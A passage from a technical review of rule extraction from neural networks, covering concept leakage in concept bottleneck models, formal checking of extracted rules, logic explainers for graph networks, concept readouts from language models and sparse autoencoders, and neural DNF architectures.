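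The simplifier or a fixed convention decides the formula's answer on don't-care rows, and ordinary test data seldom show whether that answer matches the network's. The problem appears when the data shift. Suppose a formula agrees with the network on 95% of samples from the other rows, and 20% of a new hospital's patients fall on don't-care rows. Overall agreement could then be anywhere from 76%, if the formula and the network disagree on all of those patients, to 96%, if they agree on all of them.

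Barbiero and colleagues label their fidelity results "out-of-distribution" but computed them by cross-validation within each dataset, so the results don't show how fidelity changes under distribution shift.

Monitoring the share of new samples that fall on unfamiliar rows is easy because it requires no labels. A cautious system can return "unknown" for those rows instead of applying the formula.

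### Concept leakage

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, and g gives the "red wing" concept a score of 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for the other. Both scores become "true", so a formula can't tell the species apart. The network can do so perfectly with a cut-off of 0.75. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class that graded scores ĉ add to the true/false concepts c:

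I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In this example the first entropy is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. The network can use all of this information, but the formula has no access to it.

Researchers described the problem soon after concept bottlenecks appeared. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. The paper concluded that joint training puts information about the class into the network before the concept layer, and that independent training might be the only scheme that meets all the paper's requirements. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traced the failures it found to the flexibility of graded scores, but warned that true/false concepts might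 not eliminate leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts a demonstration in which a network must tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts. If these are "three" and "four", true/false values identify only those two digits, and the network has to guess on the other eight. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 60% when all ten digits are equally common. Graded scores can allow higher accuracy because they also reflect how much the other digits resemble a three or a four.

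Leakage needn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least correlated with the class. One simple classifier is trained on their true labels and another on their predicted scores. If the second predicts the class much better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

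*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures two kinds of leakage separately: extra information about the class and extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied such measures to four designs. For leakage about the class, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, scored 0.098. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which explains the low score and means that a formula over those concepts could still describe the model poorly. These figures come from a single training run.

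### The audit of the bird benchmark

Saralajew and colleagues examined where concept models get their accuracy on the bird photographs. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species from a network's concept scores alone. If a probe does worse than the network, the network may be using information outside its scores. If thresholding the scores lowers the probe's accuracy, their size also helps predict the species. Each network learned its concepts from either the majority vote for each species or an annotator's judgment of each photograph.

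| model and concept labels | network | probe on scores | probe on thresholded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard bottleneck, by species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, by species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| standard bottleneck, by photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, by photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM uses a lot of information that its scores don't contain. A probe on its concept vectors recovered most of the missing accuracy. The gap for the standard bottleneck is harder to interpret because its classifier was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was not.

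With species-level labels, thresholding lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the pattern of true and false values still identifies the species. Making the concepts true or false therefore doesn't remove class information here. Even when the bottleneck learned from photograph-level labels, its thresholded scores predicted the species 52.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a classifier that used the annotators' own, noisy labels.

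Saralajew and colleagues' experiment with small image patches shows how class information enters the scores. It used three patch sizes, species-level labels and a probe on the scores.

| what each detector can use | concept accuracy | species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

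Most of the class information thus comes from outside a small patch, although very small patches also make shapes and patterns hard to recognise. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel version made its concept scores better at predicting the species, raising accuracy from 43% to 55%, but worse at detecting the features they name, cutting accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the patch size also changes other properties of the network, and that they studied only this dataset.

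### Whether leakage can be useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a network without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles unless it gets the missing information another way.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a network with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%. The second network still responded properly when users corrected its concepts, but this required an extra training loss that penalises classification errors made after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. For each species, the two networks shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two training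 runs of the independent bottleneck did (4.5).

This is a good argument for leakage when the goal is accurate prediction with working corrections. It is less persuasive for rule extraction, because the extra accuracy depends on information outside the 22 concepts, which no formula over them can express, and because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh the five largest. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then explain a prediction only in part, but replies that a network without leakage explains no more and predicts worse.

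### Errors in detecting concepts

If a formula and a network use the same wrong concept score, they can agree and both be wrong about the image. If a rule has four literals and g gets each concept right 95% of the time, all four are right for 0.95⁴ = 81% of images, assuming independent errors. At 80% per concept, all four are right for only 41%. Saralajew and colleagues' standard bottleneck had 95% concept accuracy when trained and evaluated on species-level labels, and 80% when trained and evaluated on photograph-level labels.

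The 95% figure is not very reassuring, because the species labels and the annotators' labels agree on only 82% of image–concept pairs. A network can therefore reach 95% only by predicting what is typical of the species. In nearly two-thirds of the mismatches, the annotator saw a feature that the species label marks as absent.

Saralajew and colleagues also checked where the scores of the 33-pixel network peaked. With species-level labels, the peak was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Training on photograph-level labels changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. The figures for leg and tail concepts remained below 10%.

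Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the CEM's score for that concept by only 0.034 on average, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. If the other concepts' scores also stay nearly constant, a formula will give the same answer as before even though the network's prediction has changed.

Evaluating a formula twice on the same photographs, once with predicted concepts and once with annotated ones, can detect this kind of error. Photograph-level labels make this comparison meaningful and improve training, but they cost more to collect than species-level ones and may lower accuracy. For the 33-pixel network, species accuracy from the scores was 25% with photograph-level labels and 43% with species-level labels.

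### Correlated concepts and unstable rules

When two concepts usually occur together, as a black crown and a black throat do, the extracted rule can switch between them with little change in accuracy. Suppose the two concepts differ on only two birds in a hundred, and the species label matches the crown on the first and the throat on the second. If both concepts match the label on the other 98 birds, each is 99% accurate. In five-fold cross-validation, leaving out the first bird favours the throat rule, and leaving out the second favours the crown rule. Such switching may explain some of the low consistency of the entropy network's rules for intensive-care patients.

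*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* indicates how strong these correlations are. It models each image as a mixture of typical combinations of concepts. On the bird photographs, the negative log-likelihood of the complete set of concepts was 1.2, compared with 16.6 for a bottleneck that treats the concepts as independent. On average, this makes the correct combination about five million times more probable. However, the labels exaggerate the effect, because all photographs of a species have the same labels.

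The choice between equally accurate rules matters when someone changes one concept but not the other. If only the crown concept changes, the crown rule can predict a different output while the throat rule does not, and the network may depend on either concept or both. One can test a rule by replacing a concept with its closest correlate and measuring accuracy and fidelity again. If neither changes, the data don't justify preferring one version, and reporting both is more honest. Merging the correlated concepts into one, such as "black head", makes the rules more stable but less detailed.

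### Behaviour and computation

Ragno and colleagues object more generally that a rule built from a truth table after training is not guaranteed to match the model. The table contains inputs and outputs, so the rule describes the model's behaviour on a sample, not the computation behind it. Two networks would yield the same formula for exclusive or even if one added the outputs of two hidden neurons and the other stored the four answers.

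Ciravegna and colleagues argue that a logic formula is measurable, since anyone can compute its accuracy, fidelity and consistency. For example, if a formula agrees with the network on all of 1,000 independent test samples, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of samples from the same source.

Measured fidelity is only the average agreement between the formula and the network on data like that used to measure it. It doesn't show where they still disagree or what happens after a user changes a concept. Ciravegna and colleagues write that explanations from a network designed to be interpretable "will perfectly match the classifier predictions", but their own fidelity results contradict this. Measuring fidelity is enough if the formula will serve as a summary or a substitute classifier. Claims about how the network computes its answer need other evidence, such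 as a design whose rules come directly from its weights.

### Checking a rule over all inputs

Formal checking proves whether a rule holds for every possible input, rather than measuring agreement on a test set. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule holds only if every input that satisfies φ produces an output that satisfies ψ. An "if and only if" formula needs a check in each direction. The check must also cover all possible values of the concepts that the formula omits, so that it accounts for any influence they have on the output.

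A ReLU network can compute exclusive or by adding max(0, c1 − c2) and max(0, c2 − c1). Its output is |c1 − c2|, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it classifies all four combinations of 0 and 1 correctly. But the rule "if c1 ≥ 0.5 and c2 < 0.5, then the output is at least 0.5" fails for the input (0.6, 0.4), where the output is 0.2. It fails on half of the square to which it applies. If the condition is instead c1 ≥ 0.75 and c2 ≤ 0.25, the difference is always at least 0.5, so the rule holds for every such input.

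A larger ReLU network is also linear for each pattern of active neurons, so a linear program can search each pattern for a counterexample. This is difficult because n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns.

Wurm proves that the checking problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Any counterexample therefore has a short certificate that a computer can verify quickly, but no known algorithm settles every case in polynomial time. The certificate lists the active neurons and the conditions that hold, which leaves only linear inequalities to solve. To prove hardness, Wurm turns any 3-SAT problem (a logic puzzle made of three-literal clauses) into a network that outputs 1 on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Proving the rule "the output is always below 1" then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. The result also holds for "M of N" rules and for networks with true/false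 neurons. It concerns the worst case, so checking a small network may still be easy. The proofs don't cover networks with sigmoid hidden neurons, such as the ψ network.

Wurm also considers whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive, meaning that they allow at most one output for each input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for general rules. But it is easy to check whether two class formulas in DNF can both be true by comparing their terms in pairs, because two terms can both be true unless one contains a literal that the other negates. This check would have exposed the overlap between the published rules for recovery and non-recovery. Finding an input that satisfies neither formula is harder in general, but with few concepts one can go through the whole truth table.

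Wurm also proves that if a finite set of rules about individual inputs and outputs fully determines a ReLU network's function, that function must be constant. If the function is not constant, one can shift its outputs slightly within some region without breaking a rule. A DNF can therefore determine a network's true/false answers but not the graded scores behind them.

A proof about f also does not establish whether g detects concepts correctly. Extending the proof to the image would require defining "has a crest" precisely in terms of pixels, and we train a concept detector because we lack such a definition.

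## Rules over concepts that were discovered and not labelled

Molecules and sentences often have no labelled concepts, and sometimes nobody knows which concepts would matter. An algorithm then has to find candidate concepts in the data or the network and turn them into true/false values, and someone has to work out what they mean. The rest of the extraction procedure barely changes, but a formula that closely matches the network can now mislead readers because its concepts may be named wrongly.

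### From a graph network to a formula

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which extracts rules from graph neural networks. These networks classify graphs, meaning nodes joined by edges, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. GLGExplainer leaves the trained network f as it is and builds a second model that imitates it:

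1. Find local explanations. An existing program, PGExplainer, weights each edge of a graph by its importance to f's answer. Dropping the edges below a cut-off leaves a few separate pieces.
2. Embed them. A small graph network turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
3. Compare them with prototypes. The model also learns m vectors of the same length, one per concept. If D_i is the squared distance from a piece to prototype i, the piece's share in concept i is r_i / Σ_l r_l, where r_i = (D_i + 1) / (D_i + ε) and ε is a small constant.
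4. Discretise. The concept with the largest share gets the value 1 and the others get 0. As in TT-Sparse, the backward pass uses the soft values instead, a device known as the straight-through trick.
5. Pool. A concept is true of the whole graph if at least one of its pieces belongs to it.
6. Extract the formula. An entropy-based LEN learns to predict f's answers, not the true labels, from the m true/false values. Its truth table then gives a DNF for each class.

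Suppose the prototypes represent a house, a grid and a wheel, and a graph has two pieces with shares (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.20, 0.10, 0.70). Discretising gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and pooling gives (1, 0, 1), so the minterm is house ∧ ¬grid ∧ wheel. Pooling discards the number of houses and how the pieces connect.

Every piece must join a concept, even if it resembles none of them. A piece at squared distances of 50 and 60 from two prototypes has nearly equal shares, but it still becomes an example of the nearer one. Two extra loss terms make such poor matches less common by pulling each piece towards some prototype and each prototype towards some piece.

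Azzolin and colleagues switched off the entropy layer's sparse attention, which makes each class rely on a few concepts. They argue that training already favours predictive concepts and that discretisation ties each piece to one concept. The truth tables stay small because they set m, the number of concepts, to 6, 2 and 4 for their three datasets, which gives full tables of 64, 4 and 16 rows. The entropy-based LEN is then used only to produce the formula.

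### What GLGExplainer recovered

The table gives average test results over five runs, except that purity comes from the best run.

| dataset | task | fidelity | formula accuracy | concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 random graphs: do they contain exactly two of the motifs house, grid and wheel? | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules: do they cause mutations? | 81% | 79% | 100% |
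| Hospital Interaction Network | 1,760 networks of face-to-face contacts: is the person at the centre a doctor or a nurse? | 85% | 85% | 78% |

Fidelity here compares f with the LEN, not with the formula. The formula's fidelity to f should be similar, because the LEN receives only true/false values. An ablation by Azzolin and colleagues supports this. Without discretisation, the LEN still imitated f well, but the fidelity of the extracted formulas fell by more than half. An entropy penalty on the shares didn't produce the same benefit as discretisation. They suspect that, without discretisation, the LEN uses a piece's exact position among the prototypes, which no formula over the concepts can express.

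Purity is the percentage of pieces in a concept's cluster that have the cluster's most common annotation, averaged over the clusters. Coarse annotations made the perfect score on Mutagenicity easier to reach. Each piece was annotated either as the known motif, a nitro group (NO2), or as "Others", so a cluster of unrelated fragments counts as pure if none of them is NO2. Azzolin and colleagues also chose PGExplainer's cut-off on this dataset by how well its output matched the known motif, so the discovery was not entirely unsupervised. The resulting rule, "mutagenic if and only if NO2 is present", leaves about a fifth of f's answers unexplained.

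The printed formulas are also shorter than the full ones because they omit all negated literals. For BAMultiShapes, the two class formulas have 22 literals as printed and 84 in full. As printed, they contradict each other. Concept 3 is enough for class 0, and concepts 3 and 4 together are enough for class 1, so a graph with both concepts satisfies both formulas.

### The flaw that the formula exposed

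In BAMultiShapes, a graph with all three motifs belongs to class 0, like graphs with one motif or none. The network f misclassified every three-motif graph in its training data, although it correctly classified at least 85% of every other group. GLGExplainer's formula also puts the three-motif combination in class 1, so it matches f's behavior rather than the labels. Three-motif graphs are rare and the test set contains none, so f's 99% test accuracy would not have revealed the error.

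This is the best evidence that the method can help with debugging, although Azzolin and colleagues could recognise the mistake only because they had written the correct rule themselves. The result is also harder to interpret because one of the six concepts is a "Mix" cluster of pieces that contain at least two motifs and occur only in class 1. If a three-motif piece also falls into this cluster, the formula can't separate two motifs from three, even if f does. Retraining f until it classifies these graphs correctly and then extracting the formula again would settle the question.

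"Mix" is also nearly another name for class 1, so much of the logic is inside the concept rather than in the formula. To make the rule readable, Azzolin and colleagues rewrote "Mix" as an AND of the shapes it contains.

### Checking the subgraphs that readers see

A GLGExplainer concept is a cluster in a ten-dimensional space, but readers see only one example subgraph from it. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LogicXGNN* that fidelity should measure the rule as readers see it. To compute their "data-grounded fidelity", they treat the displayed subgraphs as the concepts, search for them in the input graph, apply the rules and compare the result with f's output. An input that satisfies the rules of several classes, or of none, counts as an error. They tested GLGExplainer, their own method and GraphTrail, a 2024 method that also produces logical formulas over subgraphs.

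| dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31% | 80% | 83% |
| Mutagenicity | 39% | 66% | 81% |
| BBBP (molecules) | no rules | 50% | 85% |

GLGExplainer's 31% and its original 96% measure different things. The 96% is for a rule whose concepts a computer evaluates with the learned embedding, while the 31% is what someone would get by searching for the pictured subgraphs. The 31% matters more if people will use the rule by hand. The networks and training runs also differ, and Geng and colleagues ran their competitors' methods themselves.

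GraphTrail scores 50% on BBBP, with a standard deviation of zero over three seeds. Its rules for BBBP cover only one class and use chemically impossible subgraphs, so they never apply. All molecules in the other class then count as correct by default, which makes the class-weighted score exactly 50%. Geng and colleagues write that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity is chemically valid either, but they report 62% validity over three seeds. Their claim that none is valid may describe a single run.

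LogicXGNN avoids the problem by defining concepts more strictly. Each concept combines the exact shape of a node's neighbourhood with an on/off pattern of the node's activations. A decision tree chooses which activations to use and the threshold for each. The concept is true of a graph if at least one node has both the shape and the pattern. A second tree, built on these concepts, gives the class rules. Each input follows only one path through this tree, so it can't satisfy the rules of two classes. Further trees translate the activation patterns into input features, such as the type of atom. In the paper's toy example, the final rule puts a graph in class 1 if some node has exactly two edges.

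Requiring exact shapes splits one motif into many concepts, so the rules for BAMultiShapes refer to concepts numbered as high as 280, although the data contain only three motifs. The full rule appears only when the tree is ten levels deep. The rules also vary between runs. On Mutagenicity, stability across runs was 67%, well above GLGExplainer's 40%.

*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) argues that Boolean formulas can't show how much each concept contributes and are only proxies for the network's prediction. It instead proposes a graph network with a built-in concept layer, whose "soft" rules give each concept a weight. The objection about proxies applies to any rule extracted after training, including a weighted one. The objection about contributions raises the question of how much a formula loses by leaving out weights.

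### Reading concepts from inside a language model

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits both kinds of rule to the same concepts. It studies language models fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text. Its main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) by a vector that changes from layer to layer. At the end, a matrix U converts the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. J-Miner applies the same conversion to the vectors in intermediate layers:

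r = U · Norm(J h),

where h is the intermediate vector, Norm is the model's usual rescaling and J is a matrix that translates the layer's vectors into the form the last layer uses. J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final vectors, estimated on 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring vocabulary entries at each inspected layer and position and merges them into one set per text. A concept such as "bad" is true for a text if "bad" is in that set. J-Miner excludes the class names and words from the prompt, since a concept called "spam" would make the explanation circular.

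This produces hundreds or thousands of candidates. J-Miner drops those that are true for fewer than 3% of the texts and ranks the rest by their trigger-rate gap,

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|,

where π₁(v) is the share of texts for which v is true among those the classifier assigns to class 1, and π₀(v) is the same share for class 0. If "cash" is true for 70% of messages classified as spam and 20% of the others, the gap is 0.5. The rule "spam if cash" then matches 70% of the first group and 80% of the second, an average of 75%. In general, the best rule using only v has an average of ½ + Δ(v)/2, so the ranking is optimal for rules with one concept.

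J-Miner's ranking isn't optimal for combinations of concepts. In the staircase-lamp example, each switch has a gap of zero, so J-Miner would rank both last. It also couldn't express the XOR rule, because its Boolean rules are AND/OR trees with at most five literals in which each concept may occur only once, and XOR needs each concept twice. J-Miner searches these trees and picks the one that best matches the classifier on the data used for construction. Any such tree can be expanded into a DNF, though the DNF is sometimes longer. For example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) becomes four terms with eight literals in total.

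The alternative is a linear scorecard, which adds up the weights of the true concepts and compares the total with a cut-off. Both types of rule use the 16 top-ranked concepts. The table gives their fidelity on test data, along with that of a scorecard over 16 words that appear in the text.

| task | Boolean rule, up to 5 literals | scorecard, 16 concepts | scorecard, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
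| SMS spam | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| sentiment | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| formality | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| toxicity | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| average | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

The short Boolean rules lose less than three points on average, so the weights add fairly little here, except on film reviews and sarcasm. The choice of concepts matters far more. (Always giving the commoner answer would match the classifier on 50% to 57% of texts.)

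The concepts are not simple word detectors, since on average only 9.8% of activations occur in texts that contain the concept's name. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for instance, the model's state at "soooo" activates the concept "amazing". Scorecards refitted without any literal matches had almost the same fidelity, 88.6%.

### Does the rule follow the classifier's mistakes?

A rule that has only learned the task will agree with any accurate classifier, so Gao and colleagues looked at the 281 test examples that the classifiers got wrong. The 16-concept scorecards made the same mistake on 186 of them (66.2%), compared with 143 (50.9%) for the literal-word scorecards.

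They also fitted control scorecards that used the same concepts but took their weights from the true labels. These reproduced 179 of the mistakes (63.7%), and their overall fidelity was 88.7%, against 88.8% for the originals. Fitting the weights to the classifier's answers therefore made almost no difference. The rules reproduce many of the mistakes because the concepts come from inside the classifier. When it misreads a text, its internal states probably reflect the misreading. The control isn't completely independent of the classifier's answers, since J-Miner chose the concepts by how well they predict those answers.

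The published figures also imply that the scorecards match about 90% of the classifiers' correct decisions but 66% of their mistakes. A rule is therefore less reliable for explaining why a classifier went wrong than for explaining a correct decision.

### The deletion tests

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the words where a concept appears affect the classifier's output. For each text, they took the true concept that contributed most to the scorecard and deleted the words where it had appeared. They checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. In one comment classified as toxic, the concept "hate" appeared at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words reversed the classification, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

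Averaged across the six tasks, deleting the targeted words moved the score in the predicted direction 61% of the time, compared with 49% for deleting the same number of random words. The difference was statistically significant on every task and ranged from 7 percentage points for sarcasm to 21 for toxicity. The test covers only some of the texts (219 of 600 for toxicity) because it requires an active concept that maps cleanly onto a limited number of words.

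Deleting words changes many internal states at once, so Gao and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the causal effect of a single concept. That would require changing the concept's internal signal while leaving the text unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

A sparse autoencoder offers another way of finding concepts inside a network. It rewrites an activation vector a as a sum Σ_j c_j p_j, where the p_j are learned directions, often thousands of them, and only a few of the strengths c_j are above zero for any input. One common training loss is

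‖a − Σ_j c_j p_j‖² + λ Σ_j c_j,

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions. Each direction, or feature, is a candidate concept without a name.

For four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as true if its strength anywhere in the text reached half its maximum on the construction data. They then ranked the features and fitted scorecards as before. The table compares these features with J-Miner's usual readout and with a plain readout that leaves out the matrix J.

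| task | J-Miner readout | plain readout | autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxicity | 90.5% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| formality | 95.3% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| sentiment | 84.3% | 86.2% | 81.7% |
| film reviews | 89.5% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| average | 89.9% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

The autoencoder features did best on three tasks and worst on sentiment. The features were tested here only in scorecards, not in Boolean rules.

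The two readouts differ much more in the names they give concepts than in fidelity. Of the 64 concepts selected with J-Miner's readout, 63 have names that are complete English words. With the plain readout, only 24 do, and the rest have names that are fragments, such as "erci" and "pekt", or text in non-Latin scripts. Yet the rules from the plain readout match the classifier slightly better, so high fidelity is no evidence that the names in a rule are right.

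Another experiment shows that fidelity can rise even when some concept values are wrong. Gao and colleagues trained a small text model to predict the 16 concept values directly from the text, then put its predictions into the unchanged scorecards. The model got an average of 3.7 of the 16 values wrong, but fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained the model to predict the classifier's verdicts, the concept values became less accurate overall and fidelity rose further, to 93.3%. The errors tended to push the score towards the classifier's verdict, which resembles the leakage found in labelled bottlenecks.

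### What "not" means for a discovered concept

In a rule over labelled concepts, "no red wing" describes the bird, whereas "not bad" in a J-Miner rule means only that "bad" was never in the top three at the inspected layers and positions. A scathing review can satisfy "not bad" if "awful", "worse" and "terrible" fill those three places. Gao and colleagues state that NOT in their rules means the printed word was not observed, rather than meaning its opposite.

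Other methods have versions of this problem. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023) classifies breast tissue from graphs of its cells. It groups the network's activations for individual cells into clusters, treats each cluster as a concept and trains a μ network on the resulting concept scores. An image's score for a concept is the number of its cells in that cluster divided by the number in the image's largest cluster. If an image has 40 cells in its largest cluster and 15 dividing cells in another, it scores 0.375 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, a rule could then describe the image as having "no dividing cells".

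| method | a concept is true if | "not" also covers |
|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | the local explainer highlights a piece nearest to its prototype | motifs that are in the graph but not highlighted |
| breast-tissue graphs | its cluster has more than half as many cells as the largest one | smaller numbers of such cells |
| LogicXGNN | at least one node has the exact shape and activation pattern | slightly different shapes |
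| J-Miner | its word is in the top three at some layer and position | words that never rank above fourth |
| autoencoder features in J-Miner | its strength reaches half its maximum somewhere | weaker activations |

Positive literals are usually safer to interpret than negated ones, because one can inspect the piece, cell or word that made them true, while a negated literal has no such evidence. This matters especially for DNF, because every minterm negates all the selected concepts that are false in its row.

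### What a name guarantees

Concepts found by clustering are numbered but not named. Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues found that their μ network classified one image as invasive cancer because of concepts 8 and 79 out of 128. After looking at typical examples, they judged that concept 8 showed cells that were probably dividing and concept 79 showed unusually complex nuclei. They leave the definitive names to medical experts.

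*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) automated the naming for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and named each feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words. Every feature gets a name this way, even when no word fits. One feature for arch bridges and another for suspension bridges were both named "bridges". When they removed that word from the vocabulary, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and a well-known suspension bridge, respectively.

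In their user study, people rated features as less coherent when the nearest word was further away, so a large distance suggests that a name may be a poor one. A stronger check is to use the names to choose which concepts to keep or remove, then measure the effect on accuracy. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds on photographs whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird. On test photographs with mixed backgrounds, keeping only the concepts whose names were relevant to birds raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, while removing those concepts cut it to 60.8%. The selected concepts therefore carried much of the bird-related information, although the test doesn't verify each name separately.

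More thorough checks take more work, which is a reason to select concepts before naming them. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects features one at a time from a pool of 8,192 autoencoder features, each time choosing one that helps explain where the current concepts fail to reproduce an existing classifier's output. For a simple task with ten image classes, this leaves 34 concepts. An AI agent then studies each concept for up to 25 rounds. It looks at the images that activate the concept most, forms a hypothesis, and generates or edits images to test it. For example, it can change an object's colour but not its shape to see whether the concept still activates.

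The agent still makes naming mistakes. It named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it more plausibly show the handles of chainsaws, one of the ten classes. The concept consistently activates on gripped mechanical parts, so a consistency score would not have revealed the error. Stammer and colleagues recommend that humans review the agent's names, and they describe verifying those names as an open problem.

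For text, the test of a description is how well it predicts a concept's activations. A language model describes the concept in one sentence, based on the documents that activate it most. Using only that sentence, the model then rates how strongly 20 other documents should activate the concept. Half of these documents activate it strongly. With a trained classifier as the target, the correlation between the ratings and the real activations averaged 0.47 for news topics and 0.53 for medical abstracts. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the activations.

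AnyBottle combines its concepts with a weighted sum rather than a logical formula, and by default it uses graded values. With the true/false values that a DNF needs, it selected more concepts on all six image datasets, including 90 instead of 34 on the simple task. Stammer and colleagues stress that their selection aims at "faithfulness, not correctness", so if the original classifier relies on a misleading shortcut, the selected concepts should reproduce it. This is desirable for rule extraction, as long as the shortcut gets a name people can recognise.

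One could measure how the names affect a rule by giving people only the names, having them mark which concepts are present in new inputs, and applying the rule to their marks. If the rule matched the network on 90% of inputs with the machine's concept values but on only 70% with people's marks, readers who relied on the names would predict the network much less accurately than the published fidelity suggests.

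## Networks whose structure is already a rule

The methods described so far don't restrict how a network computes its answer, and they derive rules from its behaviour after training. The alternative is to constrain the network so that the formula can be read directly from its weights. This requires no sample of the network's behaviour, and the weights also determine the answer for combinations of concepts that never occurred in the data. However, the network loses some flexibility and usually has to work with true/false concepts instead of graded scores.

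### Neural DNF models

A neural DNF model has a layer of AND-like nodes followed by a layer of OR-like nodes, so it has the shape of a DNF. Cingillioglu and Russo introduced the design in 2021 in a system called pix2rule, and Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, extended it to problems with many classes. Inputs range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each node computes

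y = tanh(Σ w_i x_i + β), with β = δ(max |w_i| − Σ |w_i|).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and a positive output counts as true. A positive weight includes a concept in the rule, a negative weight includes its negation, and a zero weight leaves the concept out. The node is an AND when δ is 1 and an OR when δ is −1.

Suppose an AND node has three weights of size 6. Its bias is 6 − 18 = −12. If all three literals are true, the weighted inputs and bias add up to 18 − 12 = 6. If one is false, they add up to 6 − 12 = −6. Since tanh(6) is almost exactly 1, the node behaves like a logical AND. With δ = −1, the bias is +12, and a single true literal makes the total positive. Training starts with δ at about a tenth of its final size and increases it gradually, because the full bias makes learning unstable at first.

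Trained weights are rarely exactly 0 or ±6, so reading off the formula takes a few more steps. Baugh and colleagues first delete weights that barely affect performance and retrain the rest. They then choose a cut-off τ, change every weight larger than τ in absolute value to 6 or −6, and set the others to 0. They try a range of τ values and keep the one with the best validation score.

When there are several classes, an ordinary classifier picks the one with the largest output, so training doesn't stop two outputs from being positive. With raw outputs of −2, 1.5 and 3, the classifier picks the third class, but the formulas for the second and third classes are both true. Baugh and colleagues therefore add a fixed layer during training that turns every class false if two or more are true, and remove it before extracting the rules. Without the layer, nothing in the structure enforces a single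 prediction, although they describe the result as guaranteed to predict exactly one class. Their scoring also allows for inputs that receive several classes.

### Why thresholding the weights loses accuracy

The choice of τ assumes that each literal is either in the rule or out of it. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, show that a trained AND node often has no such division. For true/false inputs, the total inside tanh simplifies to

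max |w_i| − 2 × (sum of |w_i| over the literals that fail).

The node is therefore true exactly when the combined weight of the failed literals is less than half the largest weight. If all weights are equal, the node is true only when no literal fails, but if some weights are small, it can stay true when a few of those literals fail.

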